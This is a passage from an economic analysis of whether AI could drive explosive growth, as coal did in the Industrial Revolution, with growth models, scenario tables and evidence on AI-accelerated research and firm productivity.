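The 0.95 is the rise from 0.07% to 1.02%. Clancy's result is about 2.8% a year for the leading economies.

Yearly variation is a questionable measure, however, because much of it in a farming economy came from the weather. Suppose the standard deviation was 4 percentage points before the Industrial Revolution and is 2 points now. Growth of 2% today would then have to rise to about 2.5% to match the British change. If harvests had been steadier and the old standard deviation had been only 1 point, growth would have to rise to 3.9%, even though technology would have improved just as much.

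Comparing longer periods is fairer, since the Industrial Revolution was remarkable for how long growth lasted. Clancy's point still partly holds, because English income per person also grew for decades after the Black Death and again in the late seventeenth century. But the population was falling both times, and total output grew much more slowly than in the first half of the nineteenth century. Explosive growth is defined by total output, and by that measure the Industrial Revolution was well outside earlier experience.

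| How one measures the British change | Change in growth per person | Equivalent today, starting from 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio, Clancy's dates | 0.07% to 1.02%, 15 times | About 30% |
| Ratio, Broadberry's averages for 1270–1700 and 1700–1870 | 0.20% to 0.48%, 2.4 times | 4.8% |
| Percentage points, Clancy's dates | 0.95 points | About 3% |
| Yearly variation, Clancy | – | About 2.8% |

Clancy's calculation is a good reason not to treat the fifteenfold ratio as a precedent for 30% growth, but it doesn't limit how far growth could rise. The size of a change depends on what causes it, not on how surprising it would be given what people are used to, and none of these measures includes a cause.

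### Which record to extrapolate

Someone who trusts none of these models can still reason that growth has jumped before, so it has some chance of jumping again. Davidson calls this an ignorance perspective in Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. The probability depends on how one counts. If farming and industry were the only two jumps in 12,000 years, the chance of another in any given century is about 1.7%. Hanson counts in doublings of output, since a new way of growing may need an economy of a certain size. By his count, output doubled about eight times in each of the hunting and farming eras. At 3% a year, world output doubles just over four times in a century, which makes the chance of a jump in that century about 40%. Two past jumps are too few to show which way of counting is better.

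Recent forecasts are just as far apart. Roodman (2026) says in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that a reasonable forecast from present conditions is for world growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and more countries are approaching the frontier. His long-run model still predicts infinite output, with a median date of 2047. On the smooth curve from his earlier work, growth should have reached almost 9% a year in 2026, about three times its average since 1900. The longer growth stays near 3%, the more it would have to rise in the years left before 2047.

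Halperin, writing in November 2026, describes two starting points for judging whether growth can jump again, but does not choose between them. One is the steady 2% growth of the last 150 years. The other is the last million years, over which the doubling time of world output fell from about 100,000 years to a few decades.

These records can both be accurate because they measure different things. Total output accelerated while more output led to more people. After that link ended, income per person at the frontier grew steadily. If Davidson's account of birth rates is right, 2% is the better starting point for the leading economies. The longer record becomes relevant again if more output starts to produce more researchers, or something that can do their work, as it once produced more people.

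## Whether AI can replace labour as coal replaced land

Britain's output grew faster as production came to depend less on land, which was limited, and more on coal, which could be mined in larger amounts. In today's rich countries, labour is the hardest input to expand. A firm can buy machines within months, but raising and educating a worker takes about twenty years. If AI could do people's work, firms could expand their workforce by building computers, and growth might speed up as it did in Britain.

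For this to cause explosive growth, all of the following would have to be true:

- Labour limits output now as land did before the Industrial Revolution.
- AI can replace people in most kinds of work.
- The replacement happens quickly.
- No other scarce input becomes the new limit.
- People keep buying what AI makes, and firms keep investing.

Moll and Imas give a similar list of conditions for AI to bring double-digit growth, adding that AI must automate research and must not cause very costly cyberattacks. They accept that such growth is possible in theory, but think it extremely unlikely within 10–15 years because so many things have to go right together. They have bet that American income per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. If five conditions each had an independent 70% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only 17%. But the conditions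 are probably related, since an AI that could do most jobs could also help build power stations and chip factories.

### Labour as the fixed input

American workers receive roughly 60% of national income. If this share measures how strongly output depends on labour, then

output = productivity × capital^0.4 × labour^0.6

Doubling the machinery alone raises output by 32%, because 2^0.4 is 1.32. Labour therefore limits output about as much as land did in England before 1760. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that land's exponent was 0.54 in that period.

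The case for faster growth is stronger today in one respect. In a Malthusian economy, population growth absorbed much of the gain from better techniques, but richer people no longer have more children. However, most people now live on their wages and could lose if labour's share of income fell, whereas most English people during the Industrial Revolution owned no land and so gained as land's share fell.

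Machines have also been replacing workers for a long time. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) used ChatGPT to estimate that the share of tasks American businesses had automated rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of later growth in total factor productivity would have been lost. Yet American growth stayed near 2% a year throughout the period.

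Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that their estimates of automation are rough. They find that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, but this minimum falls to 0.1 points if automation was half as fast as in ChatGPT's estimates. Even so, decades of replacing labour did not cause a second acceleration. To cause one, AI would have to replace labour much faster, or in tasks that earlier machines could not do.

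### An economy that runs without workers

Suppose machines can do everything, including building more machines. Output then depends only on capital, and Coefficient Giving gives the growth rate as

growth = s × q − δ

Here s is the share of output that people save and invest, q is the yearly output of one unit of capital, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. If people invest 25% of output, a unit of capital produces a third of a unit of output a year, and 5% of capital wears out, growth is 0.25 × 0.333 − 0.05, or 3.3% a year.

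This growth could continue without any new technology, because machines would no longer run short of workers. But it is only a ninth of the 30% threshold for explosive growth. Reaching that threshold with the same machines would require people to invest 105% of output, which is impossible.

| Share of output invested | Output per unit of capital | Capital that wears out each year | Growth a year |
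|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.33 | 5% | 3.3% |
| 40% | 0.33 | 5% | 8.3% |
| 25% | 1.4 | 5% | 30% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 30% | 30% |

Explosive growth therefore needs far more productive capital, or technical progress that soon makes it so. If q starts at a third and rises by 2% a year, growth takes about 70 years to reach 30%. If q rises by 10% a year, it takes about 12 years. (Total growth in these cases is the formula's result plus the growth of q.)

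*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) argues that capital could be this productive because an AI worker might be cheap. It starts from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second. A computer that did as much would cost about $15,000 at the hardware prices of the time. In the paper's model, investors divide their money between AI workers and ordinary capital, and the economy grows by 30% a year if they invest at least a fifth of output. In terms of the formula above, a dollar of this mixed capital produces about $1.50 a year. The calculation leaves out wear. If 30% of the equipment wore out each year, the same growth would require investing 40% of output, a share that some East Asian countries have reached.

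The result depends heavily on the estimate of how much computing the brain does. At 10^16 calculations a second, an AI worker costs $150,000, and 30% growth would require investing all output. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that hardware prices have halved about every 2.5 years, which would offset a tenfold difference in a little over eight years. They leave out the cost of robot bodies, although an industrial robot cost about $100,000.

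*The AI Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar conclusion from data on what American industries buy from one another. It estimates that a fully automated economy could double in about a year if it concentrated on making more of itself, or in about two years at moderate rates of saving. Doubling in two years means growing 41% a year. The gap between this and 3.3% comes partly from what counts as capital. Much of a country's capital is houses, offices and roads, which produce little each year for what they cost, while an economy that prioritised growth would build factories and power stations first.

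It is less clear what people would do with so much output. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that more workers without new technology might only produce more of the same goods. They answer that average incomes could rise a great deal without new inventions before everyone lived as the richest people do now. This is reasonable for housing and medical care, but harder to believe for food.

### Work that AI cannot do

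The results change if even a modest share of the work still needs people. Suppose output depends on two equally important tasks, and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. This number measures how easily one task can take the place of another. At 0.5, if one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the other, people use only about 5% more of it, so they spend less on it in total. The formula is

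output = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ x + 0.5 ÷ y)

where x and y are the amounts of each task. Suppose AI does the first task at ever lower cost.

| Amount of the automated task | Amount of the human task | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 |

Making one task free at most doubles output if the amount of the other task stays the same. Economists call the remaining task a weak link, because it limits total output however much there is of everything else. In the last row, the workers whom AI replaces all move to the human task and do it as well as the people already there, and output quadruples.

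Much of the disagreement about partial automation comes down to whether the workers and equipment freed by AI can move to work that it has not automated. If f is the share of the economy that AI does not automate and σ is the elasticity of substitution, automation multiplies output by (1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)) in Jones and Tonetti's model. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, which lets the freed workers and equipment move, it multiplies output by (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)).

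| Share automated | Elasticity | Output if freed inputs do not move | Output if they all move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| Half | 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| Nine tenths | 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| Nine tenths | 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, Jones and Tonetti calculate that if the work done by half of all labour, which is a third of the economy, became unlimited and free, GDP would rise by less than 20%. Erdil and Besiroglu's main example is the last row of the table. At 30% growth a year, output rises a hundredfold in about eighteen years. Growth of 12% a year would produce the same rise in forty years, which would be extremely fast, but not explosive.

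Freed workers would probably move to other work, but slowly and with some loss, since an accountant needs time to retrain as an electrician. The actual outcome should fall between the two columns, and closer to the last column after several decades than after a few years.

The elasticity is harder to settle. Estimates for capital and labour range from 0.3 to almost 0.9, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because firms can also respond by automating more tasks. Their best evidence comes from computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would spend a growing share of their income on it. Computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%.

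That is good evidence that a task can become almost free without taking over the economy. It is weaker evidence about AI, because past computers could not do most of the work that people do, and a machine limited to arithmetic soon runs out of useful arithmetic. A machine that can learn new jobs might keep taking on whichever task next limits output.

### How quickly the last tasks go

If AI can eventually do every task, weak links only delay its effect on growth. Suppose AI takes over 1% of all tasks each year, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and freed inputs move to the remaining tasks. If f is the share of tasks remaining, output is 1/f² times its starting level and grows at 2% ÷ f a year. Growth starts at 2%, reaches only 4% after fifty years, and rises to 20% after ninety, when a tenth of tasks remain. Automating the last tasks adds the most because they limit total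 output.

Both sides accept this pattern. An earlier model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones allowed for slow growth while bottlenecks remained and explosive growth if AI completely automated both production and research. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) writes that growth will accelerate only once machines have replaced people in the vast majority of weak links. Erdil and Besiroglu argue from the same pattern that even gradual automation would eventually lead to explosive growth. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about when the last tasks will be automated, and whether some never will be.

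In a March 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti simulate growth under different assumptions about automation. If AI continues the past pattern of automation in American business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. In this scenario, whether machines can eventually do every task makes almost no difference over that period. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite around 2060, unless some tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks always do, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people themselves improve, 0.5% a year in the simulation.

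The faster simulation already has growth at 4.2% in 2020, about twice the actual trend, so its dates are illustrative, not forecasts. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. The version of the paper that the post discusses has growth of 13% by 2040 in its fastest case, and Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%.

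*AI and explosive growth redux* finds much earlier effects in Epoch AI's own model. Growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it reaches 30% at 50–70%. With 30% of tasks automated, the simple formula above gives 20% growth only if AI takes over about 7% of all tasks every year. Partial automation can therefore cause very fast growth, but only while it is spreading very fast.

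Erdil and Besiroglu think the slowest plausible path from the first noticeable effects of AI to full automation takes 30 to 40 years. They base this on estimates of how much more computing power the hardest tasks need, but other obstacles may delay automation in hospitals, in courts or on building sites. They agree that unreliability could prevent explosive growth. If AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised in a quarter of tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is a third, output would rise only eightfold. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

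### The next scarce input

Britain's experience suggests that releasing an economy from one limit makes other inputs more important. As land's exponent in the production function fell between 1760 and 1860, the exponents on labour and capital rose. AI is now supposed to relieve the shortage of labour. Britain could also import food and cotton grown on other people's land, but the world as a whole has nowhere to import from.

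The most likely new limits are land, energy and the time it takes to build things. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that sunlight could supply about a thousand times as much energy as people now use. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could expand about 67-fold. If the need for built-up land grew as fast as output, growth of 30% a year would use up all the habitable land in sixteen years.

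Such limits would therefore allow a period of explosive growth, though perhaps a short one. How strict they are also affects technical progress. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, some output pays for research, and growth keeps accelerating only if doubling everything that investment can supply raises output by at least 60%. They think the true figure is well above that, but the evidence comes from economies where energy and building land are fairly cheap.

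Construction may be a tighter limit. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China's economy grew by about 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% at its fastest, and they think AI could help the world double that peak, to about 30%. But China was mostly installing equipment that other countries had already tested. A world growing at 30% would have to expand its mines, power grids and chip factories at that pace while also changing what they produced.

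They also use history to roughly estimate the chance that growth will meet a new limit. The growth rate has risen about thirtyfold since the farming era and has met one important new limit, slower population growth. From this, a simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance of meeting another before the growth rate rises tenfold. They think the real chance is lower, but one past case is weak evidence.

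### Buyers and investors

Cheap production raises GDP only if people want what has become cheap. Suppose people spend half their money on what AI makes, and AI's output grows by 30% a year while everything else grows by 2%. Total growth is 16%. If what AI makes becomes so cheap that people spend only a tenth of their money on it, growth falls to 4.8%. By the same arithmetic, rapid progress in cotton raised British growth only a little. Moll and Imas expect people to keep spending on goods whose production is not fully automated, such as services they value because a person provides them.

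A more pessimistic argument is that nobody could afford the output. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argues that an automated mass-market economy must decline because the workers who lose their jobs are also its customers. This does not necessarily follow, because whatever the economy sells is income for someone, and the owners of machines can spend or invest it. But they may prefer to hold their money if they see no customers for new factories, so a fall in wages could still cause a long recession. Governments could prevent this by taxing the owners and paying the people who had lost work.

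Investment also depends on the cost of expanding capital. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models a very capable AI that raises American GDP in 2030 by 43% if investors supply as much capital as firms want at the usual return. If investors are slow to supply it, the same AI raises GDP by only 21%, and average wages are 9% lower than they would have been without AI.

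### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues wrote their paper for Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. They set out three scenarios for the United States without assigning them probabilities.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of labour's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work in which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
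| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each one automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | |
| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

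The gain in TFP is roughly labour's share of income multiplied by the first three rows. In the substantial scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%, where 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57. GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also build more capital, 14% more in this scenario and 56% more in the extreme one.

The extreme scenario requires AI's share of labour's tasks to rise from about 1.4% in mid-2026, by the paper's starting values, to 30% three and a half years later. The resulting growth of 15.4% is about half the explosive threshold, and is the rate for a single year in which AI is spreading fast. The model covers only office, professional and sales work, which employs 62% of Americans. Once AI did all of this work, that source of growth would end unless robots took over physical work.

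New ideas add little to growth in any scenario. They make each hour of work 1.67% more productive a year without AI and 2.02% in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues say they probably underestimate this contribution, because they leave out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that more than one outside economist made the same criticism, while others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

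In the extreme scenario, total income from work would be almost the same as without AI, and nearly all the extra output would go to owners of capital. Office and professional workers would earn 11.5% less than without AI. Pay in other jobs would be 34% higher, because the work that AI cannot do would have become scarce relative to everything else.

### Labour's share of income

English land rents rose much more slowly than wages and population, which is the main evidence that production came to depend less on land. The equivalent sign for labour today would be a fall in workers' share of income. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which AI automates production and finds that this automation typically speeds up growth and lowers workers' share.

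Labour's share of income in American private business was 65% in 1950 and 67% in both 1975 and 2000, according to the data that Jones and Tonetti use. By 2023 it had fallen to 58%. The table compares the speed of this fall with land's decline and with the scenarios for AI.

| Input and period | Share at the start | Share at the end | Fall per decade, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land, England, 1760–1860 | 54% | 29% | 2.5 |
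| Labour, American business, 2000–2023 | 67% | 58% | 3.9 |
| Labour, modest scenario, 2026–2030 | 60% | 59.4% | 1.5 |
| Labour, substantial scenario, 2026–2030 | 60% | 56.1% | 10 |
| Labour, extreme scenario, 2026–2030 | 60% | 45.2% | 37 |

Labour's share of income has already fallen faster than land's did on average, and American growth did not speed up. Most of the fall came before firms began to use AI widely, so AI cannot have caused it. The figures may also overstate how much machines replaced workers, because they count all income that does not go to labour as income from capital. If large firms used their market power to raise prices, labour's share would fall even without automation. Korinek and colleagues cite an estimate that the share fell by only a little over four percentage points in the four decades after 1980.

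A further fall in labour's share would therefore be weak evidence of an acceleration unless output per worker also grew faster. An acceleration could also occur while the share stayed stable. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth approaches 10% while labour's share hardly changes, because spending on the tasks still done by people rises as fast as machines take over others. The most informative sign would be a fall of several points within a few years, together with faster growth. In the extreme scenario, labour's share falls by 15 points in four years, about three-fifths of what land's share lost in a century.

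Whether AI can replace labour also depends on how much labour AI itself needs. Coal could replace land because a mine takes up little of it. AI can replace labour on a similar scale only if few people are needed to build and run it, including those who make the chips, build the data centres, generate the electricity and fit the software to each customer's business. If every new data centre needs thousands of electricians and every customer needs a team of engineers, a shortage of workers will limit the growth of AI too.

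## Whether AI changes how knowledge is produced and absorbed

A better method of invention may have done more for Britain's long-run growth than any single machine. If AI is such a method, its effect on research could matter more than the jobs it takes over. But knowledge raises incomes only after people put it to use, which can take decades. AI could therefore greatly speed up discovery without speeding up growth for some time.

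### Proofs that a computer can check

AI's most striking research results so far are in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at a thousand lines a day would take more than 46 years, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

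Another result concerns the multiplication of matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω arithmetic operations when n is very large, and mathematicians have spent decades trying to lower the exponent ω. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, traces the record in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). Six improvements after 2010 together lowered ω by only 0.0024, to 2.3713 in 2024. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowered it to 2.25, about fifty times the combined fall from those six improvements. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) describes a later proof that nobody can lower it further.

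For very large matrices, doubling n now multiplies the work by 4.76 instead of 5.17. Earlier record-breaking methods were too slow at practical sizes, and the new one may be too, so it could be a great advance in mathematics but have little effect on the economy.

Computers can check proofs easily, so an AI can try thousands of arguments and discard the failures without taking up anyone's time. Most useful knowledge is harder to test. Mokyr mentions a Google DeepMind AI system that identified 2.2 million new crystal structures. A laboratory that made and tested ten a day would need about 600 years to get through the list. AI can help by picking out the most promising candidates, but somebody still has to make the material, and then learn to make it reliably in a factory. The Chinese steelworks that received Soviet machines without training show how hard that last step can be.

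Drug development is a further reason for caution. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending halved about every nine years, even though chemists and biologists had far better tools by the end of that period. Mokyr cites this pattern, known as Eroom's law, in his lecture.

### Discovery in other fields

The search for security flaws in software has also sped up sharply. The table shows METR's counts of flaws disclosed in some widely used software.

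| Software | Flaws in all of 2025 | Flaws in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

AI found at least 18 of the 39 flaws in OpenSSL. The practical importance of these discoveries is less clear. In the first half of 2026, the number of disclosed flaws rose 45% from the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to have used rose only 10%, perhaps because attackers need more time.

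By August, METR had found no clear speed-up in any of seven records of algorithmic progress, such as the strength of a chess program on fixed hardware. Anyone can measure whether a program has improved, so ease of checking cannot fully explain where AI succeeds. METR suggests that people have spent more on looking for security flaws, and that AI companies may be keeping their own improvements secret. But one of the seven records, the matrix exponent, fell two months later, so the lack of a speed-up in August was a poor predictor of progress even that autumn.

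Ordinary research papers had changed little by the middle of the year. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) examined about 70,000 papers and found no jump since 2022 in the number of figures, tables or theorems per paper. Brand also had AI systems review 4,800 proofs, and they found, if anything, more errors in proofs from 2025 than in earlier ones. The errors included algebra mistakes that AI could easily have caught, so many authors were apparently not using it even to check their work. Brand thinks researchers' limited attention and the need for physical tests also slow science.

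AI has clearly made research more productive in mathematics and software security. To count as a method of invention, it would have to do the same in many fields and for a long time. There is still little evidence from other fields, and it is too early to know whether the gains will last.

### How fast AI companies improve their own systems

AI researchers do most of their work on computers, so AI should help them sooner than it helps chemists or engineers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, and it measures who led the work, not how fast it went. If Claude had done its 26% instantly while people did the rest at their old speed,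 research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of work with internal data and staff interviews. It estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80% of the speed-up to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

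In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger argues that Anthropic's models may have begun to improve faster in late 2025 because of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, rather than because of AI assistants. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason with this method, and nobody credits AI assistants with that change. Anthropic's models later sped up by a similar amount. METR agrees that other factors mattered more than AI in late 2025, but thinks AI has since become the main cause.

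*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the laboratory's index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reports a later interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

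Both statements could be true. The October report measured the rate of progress, while Kavukcuoglu gave an opinion about its causes. If new ideas are becoming harder to find, AI could do a large part of the research while progress continued at its old pace. Progress may also have sped up after October.

OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which is roughly

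loss = −average of log(probability the model gave to the text that came next)

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate for METR that loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. A lower loss means better predictions. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct text rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

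Judging by pretraining loss exaggerates how much AI progress as a whole has accelerated. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. OpenAI's models therefore improved a good deal while its pretraining record was almost flat.

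The LessWrong commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to expand pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the average over the whole period, less than 0.05 a year, is a better guide. The sample of code is also small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. The record also doesn't show how much of the research was done by AI.

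METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, because METR measured the pace and also tried to identify the cause. But the study covers only one company and mostly tasks with clear answers.

### When experiments limit research

Even a doubling of research effort might raise growth only temporarily. In the idea production function with λ = 1 and φ = −2, ideas grow by 1% a year as long as research effort grows by 3%. Suppose AI doubles research effort once, and research effort then grows by 3% a year again. Ideas grow by 2% a year at first, 1.5% after about 14 years and 1.25% after about 30. Eventually, growth returns to 1% a year, and the stock of ideas is 26% larger than it would have been without the doubling (2^(1/3) is 1.26).

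For growth to stay higher, research effort has to keep growing faster. AI could make this possible, because companies can add computers much faster than universities can train scientists. But research also needs experiments. Suppose AI makes the amount of thinking available for research grow by 12% a year, while the number of experiments grows by 3%.

| Role of experiments | Growth of research effort, % a year | Growth of ideas, % a year |
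|---|---|---|
| Research needs only thinking | 12 | 4 |
| Extra thinking can partly replace experiments | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Every project needs a fixed number of experiments | 3 | 1 |

In the middle row, thinking and experiments each have an exponent of 0.5. In the last row, experiments are a weak link, and AI does nothing for long-run growth unless it also makes experiments cheaper, for example by replacing some of them with simulations. Pure mathematics is close to the first row. Drug development is probably closer to the last, since faster thinking doesn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

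AI research also needs experiments, which use computing power. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides how AI could improve itself into three stages: better models do more research work, this work adds to total research effort, and the added effort produces better models. Limited computing power could weaken the second stage. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled although its computing power for training grew no faster than before. This is evidence against the most extreme view, that extra research work hardly helps without more computing power. Davidson still thinks it plausible that computing power will limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. He considers the evidence for accelerating progress real but far from overwhelming.

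### Firms' use of AI and the cost of checking

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%.

The productivity figures show no boom so far. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) reports that American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025. After the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco adjusts for how intensively firms used their workers and machines, output per hour rose by only 0.2% over the year. These figures are nearly a year old, so they cannot reflect the latest AI models.

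Real gains could also be too small to see. Suppose a quarter of all workers are in firms that use AI, half of those workers use it for a third of their work, and it makes them 14% more productive at that work. Output then rises by 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.33 × 0.14, or about 0.6%. Spread over three years, this adds 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, which ordinary fluctuations would easily hide.

Frey expects the gains to stay small because people have to check what AI produces. AI can make plausible errors in the text it writes, whereas a search engine finds documents that someone else wrote and a spreadsheet follows fixed rules of arithmetic. In April 2026, newspapers reported that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had filed a court motion containing citations that AI had made up. The opposing lawyers found the false citations after the firm's own reviewers had missed them.

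Frey calls the time spent on such checking a verification tax. Suppose a lawyer takes ten hours to write a motion. If AI drafts it in one hour and the lawyer checks it in four, the job takes five hours. If checking takes ten hours, the job takes eleven, longer than it would have without AI. Checking time may explain why AI's effect on productivity differs so much between jobs. In one large study, AI made customer support workers about 14% more productive. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers working on their own projects were about 19% slower with AI, though METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests that newer models do make developers faster.

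The verification tax also depends on how often AI makes mistakes. Suppose a serious mistake costs a firm $100,000 and checking a document costs $400. Checking is worthwhile if more than 0.4% of documents contain a serious mistake. If AI makes a serious mistake in one of every hundred documents, the firm should check them all, but if the rate falls to one in every thousand, it should stop checking. Productivity could therefore rise suddenly once AI's error rate fell below the threshold.

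Frey's argument is strongest where mistakes are serious and hard to notice, as in medicine and law. It hardly applies to the Riemann proof, which a computer checked. Firms may find ways for computers to check more kinds of work, for instance by testing software automatically, but a computer cannot easily check whether a diagnosis or a business plan is right. Frey adds that firms that hire fewer junior staff because AI can do their work may later lack the experts to check the AI's work.

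### Demand for new discoveries

In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), Diane Coyle argues that her fellow economists pay too much attention to what AI can produce and too little to what people want. She points out that electricity generation is now only about 2% of British GDP and printing 0.5%, though the economy could not work without either. The labour needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours in the mid-nineteenth century to under half a second in the late twentieth. Once people had as much light as they wanted, making it cheaper added little to growth.

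She concludes that future growth will come from unsolved problems whose solutions people value, and that AI's own share of the economy will eventually fall. This is a good reason not to measure AI's economic effect by counting discoveries, since a million new theorems may be worth less to most people than one treatment for dementia.

But an industry's share of GDP is a poor guide to how much it once added to growth. On Crafts's figures, electricity added about half a percentage point a year to American productivity growth while factories were adopting it. AI could add as much or more while it spreads, even if it later becomes as cheap and ordinary as lighting. People still want longer lives, better housing and less illness, and better research could help with all of these. Coyle's argument is more convincing about the economy's eventual state than about how fast it grows before then.

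### Access to technical knowledge

AI may also help people use knowledge that already exists. Japan's government had to create new words and pay translators before its engineers could read Western manuals in Japanese. AI can translate a manual in seconds, explain difficult passages and answer questions about a particular machine. A mechanic who reads only Amharic or Bengali could now use instructions that exist only in German.

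AI may also pass on some tacit knowledge. In the customer support study, novices gained much more than experienced workers, and Frey attributes part of the benefit to AI spreading the best workers' methods. Support workers type most of what they do, so AI can learn from the record. Little of a furnace worker's judgement is written down, so a learner may still have to work beside someone who has it.

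Easier access to technical knowledge would mostly help countries that are still industrialising, since countries at the frontier already have the manuals. Even for countries catching up, the effect could be modest. Communist China translated tens of thousands of technical books and stayed poor, and many poor countries today need reliable electricity, investment and foreign customers more than they need instructions. No study has yet shown an effect of AI on a developing country's industry comparable to the one Juhász and colleagues found in Japan.

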